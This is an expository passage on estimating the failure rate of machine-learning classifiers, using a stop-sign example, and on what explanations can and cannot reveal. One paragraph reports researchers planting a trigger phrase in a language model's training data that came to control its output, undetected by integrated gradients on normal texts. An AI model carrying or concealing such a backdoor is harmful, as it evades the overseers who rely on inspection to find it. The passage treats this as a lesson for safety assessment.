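On the trustworthiness side, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a classifier's failure rate directly. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two quantities for each cell: the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in it, and the share λᵢ of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The failure rate is then

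λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

If 90% of stop signs appear in daylight, where the classifier misses 0.01% of them, and 10% appear at dusk, where it misses 0.2%, the overall miss rate is 0.00009 + 0.0002, or about one in 3,400, and most of the misses happen at dusk.

For three artificial datasets with only two numbers per input, the upper limits on the failure rate were between 0.0049 and 0.0083, at least 49 times the sign classifier's limit. Images have too many cells to examine them all, so Dong, Huang and colleagues sampled only some. Their standard networks had ordinary test errors of about 2% on handwritten digits and 9% on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that the data represent real use and that all inputs in a cell have the same true label. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this work meets many of their conditions, but they object to relying so heavily on statistical modelling of the learned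 component and would also want checks during operation.

None of these estimates uses explanations. Shakhovska and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap which better testing on the same data cannot close. They prove it with two models that differ in one feature, v, which is always zero in the test data. One model ignores v, and the other adds W × v to its score:

s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

Both models give identical outputs on every test input, so they score the same on accuracy, confidence and any other measure that uses only predictions. When v appears in operation, the second model can fail badly. In a demonstration on artificial data, one model was 82% accurate and the other 41%. Only examining how the model works, for example by finding the weight W, can reveal the difference before deployment.

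For the sign classifier, v could be a sticker that never appeared in the test photographs. The 30,000 trials are still useful despite the theorem, because if one stop sign in 1,000 had such a sticker, a representative test would include about 30 of them. A feature that is missing from the test can raise the miss rate well above one in 10,000 only if the test was unrepresentative or the roads have changed since. The theorem therefore shows the risk of assuming that road conditions will stay like those in the test.

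It also shows only that looking inside the model is necessary in such cases, not that an explanation will find the problem. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in a language model's training data, and the phrase eventually controlled the output almost every time. Integrated gradients on normal texts did not reveal it, because those texts did not contain the phrase. Similarly, a heatmap of a clean stop sign cannot show how the model would respond to stickers. In practice, Shakhovska and colleagues measure explanation quality by comparing the model's explanations with earlier ones from a reference period, so a classifier that had relied on the white line from the start would match its reference perfectly.

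An explanation that does find a weakness can help estimate the failure rate by prompting a targeted test, but the estimate itself comes from the test results and data on how often the weakness is encountered. Suppose a heatmap leads investigators to suspect that stickers mislead the network. They put stickers on 100 stop signs, and the network misses 30. A survey of the city finds such stickers on one stop sign in 2,000. In the formula of Dong, Huang and colleagues, stickers alone then contribute 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.00015 to the failure rate, which is already above the limit of one in 10,000.
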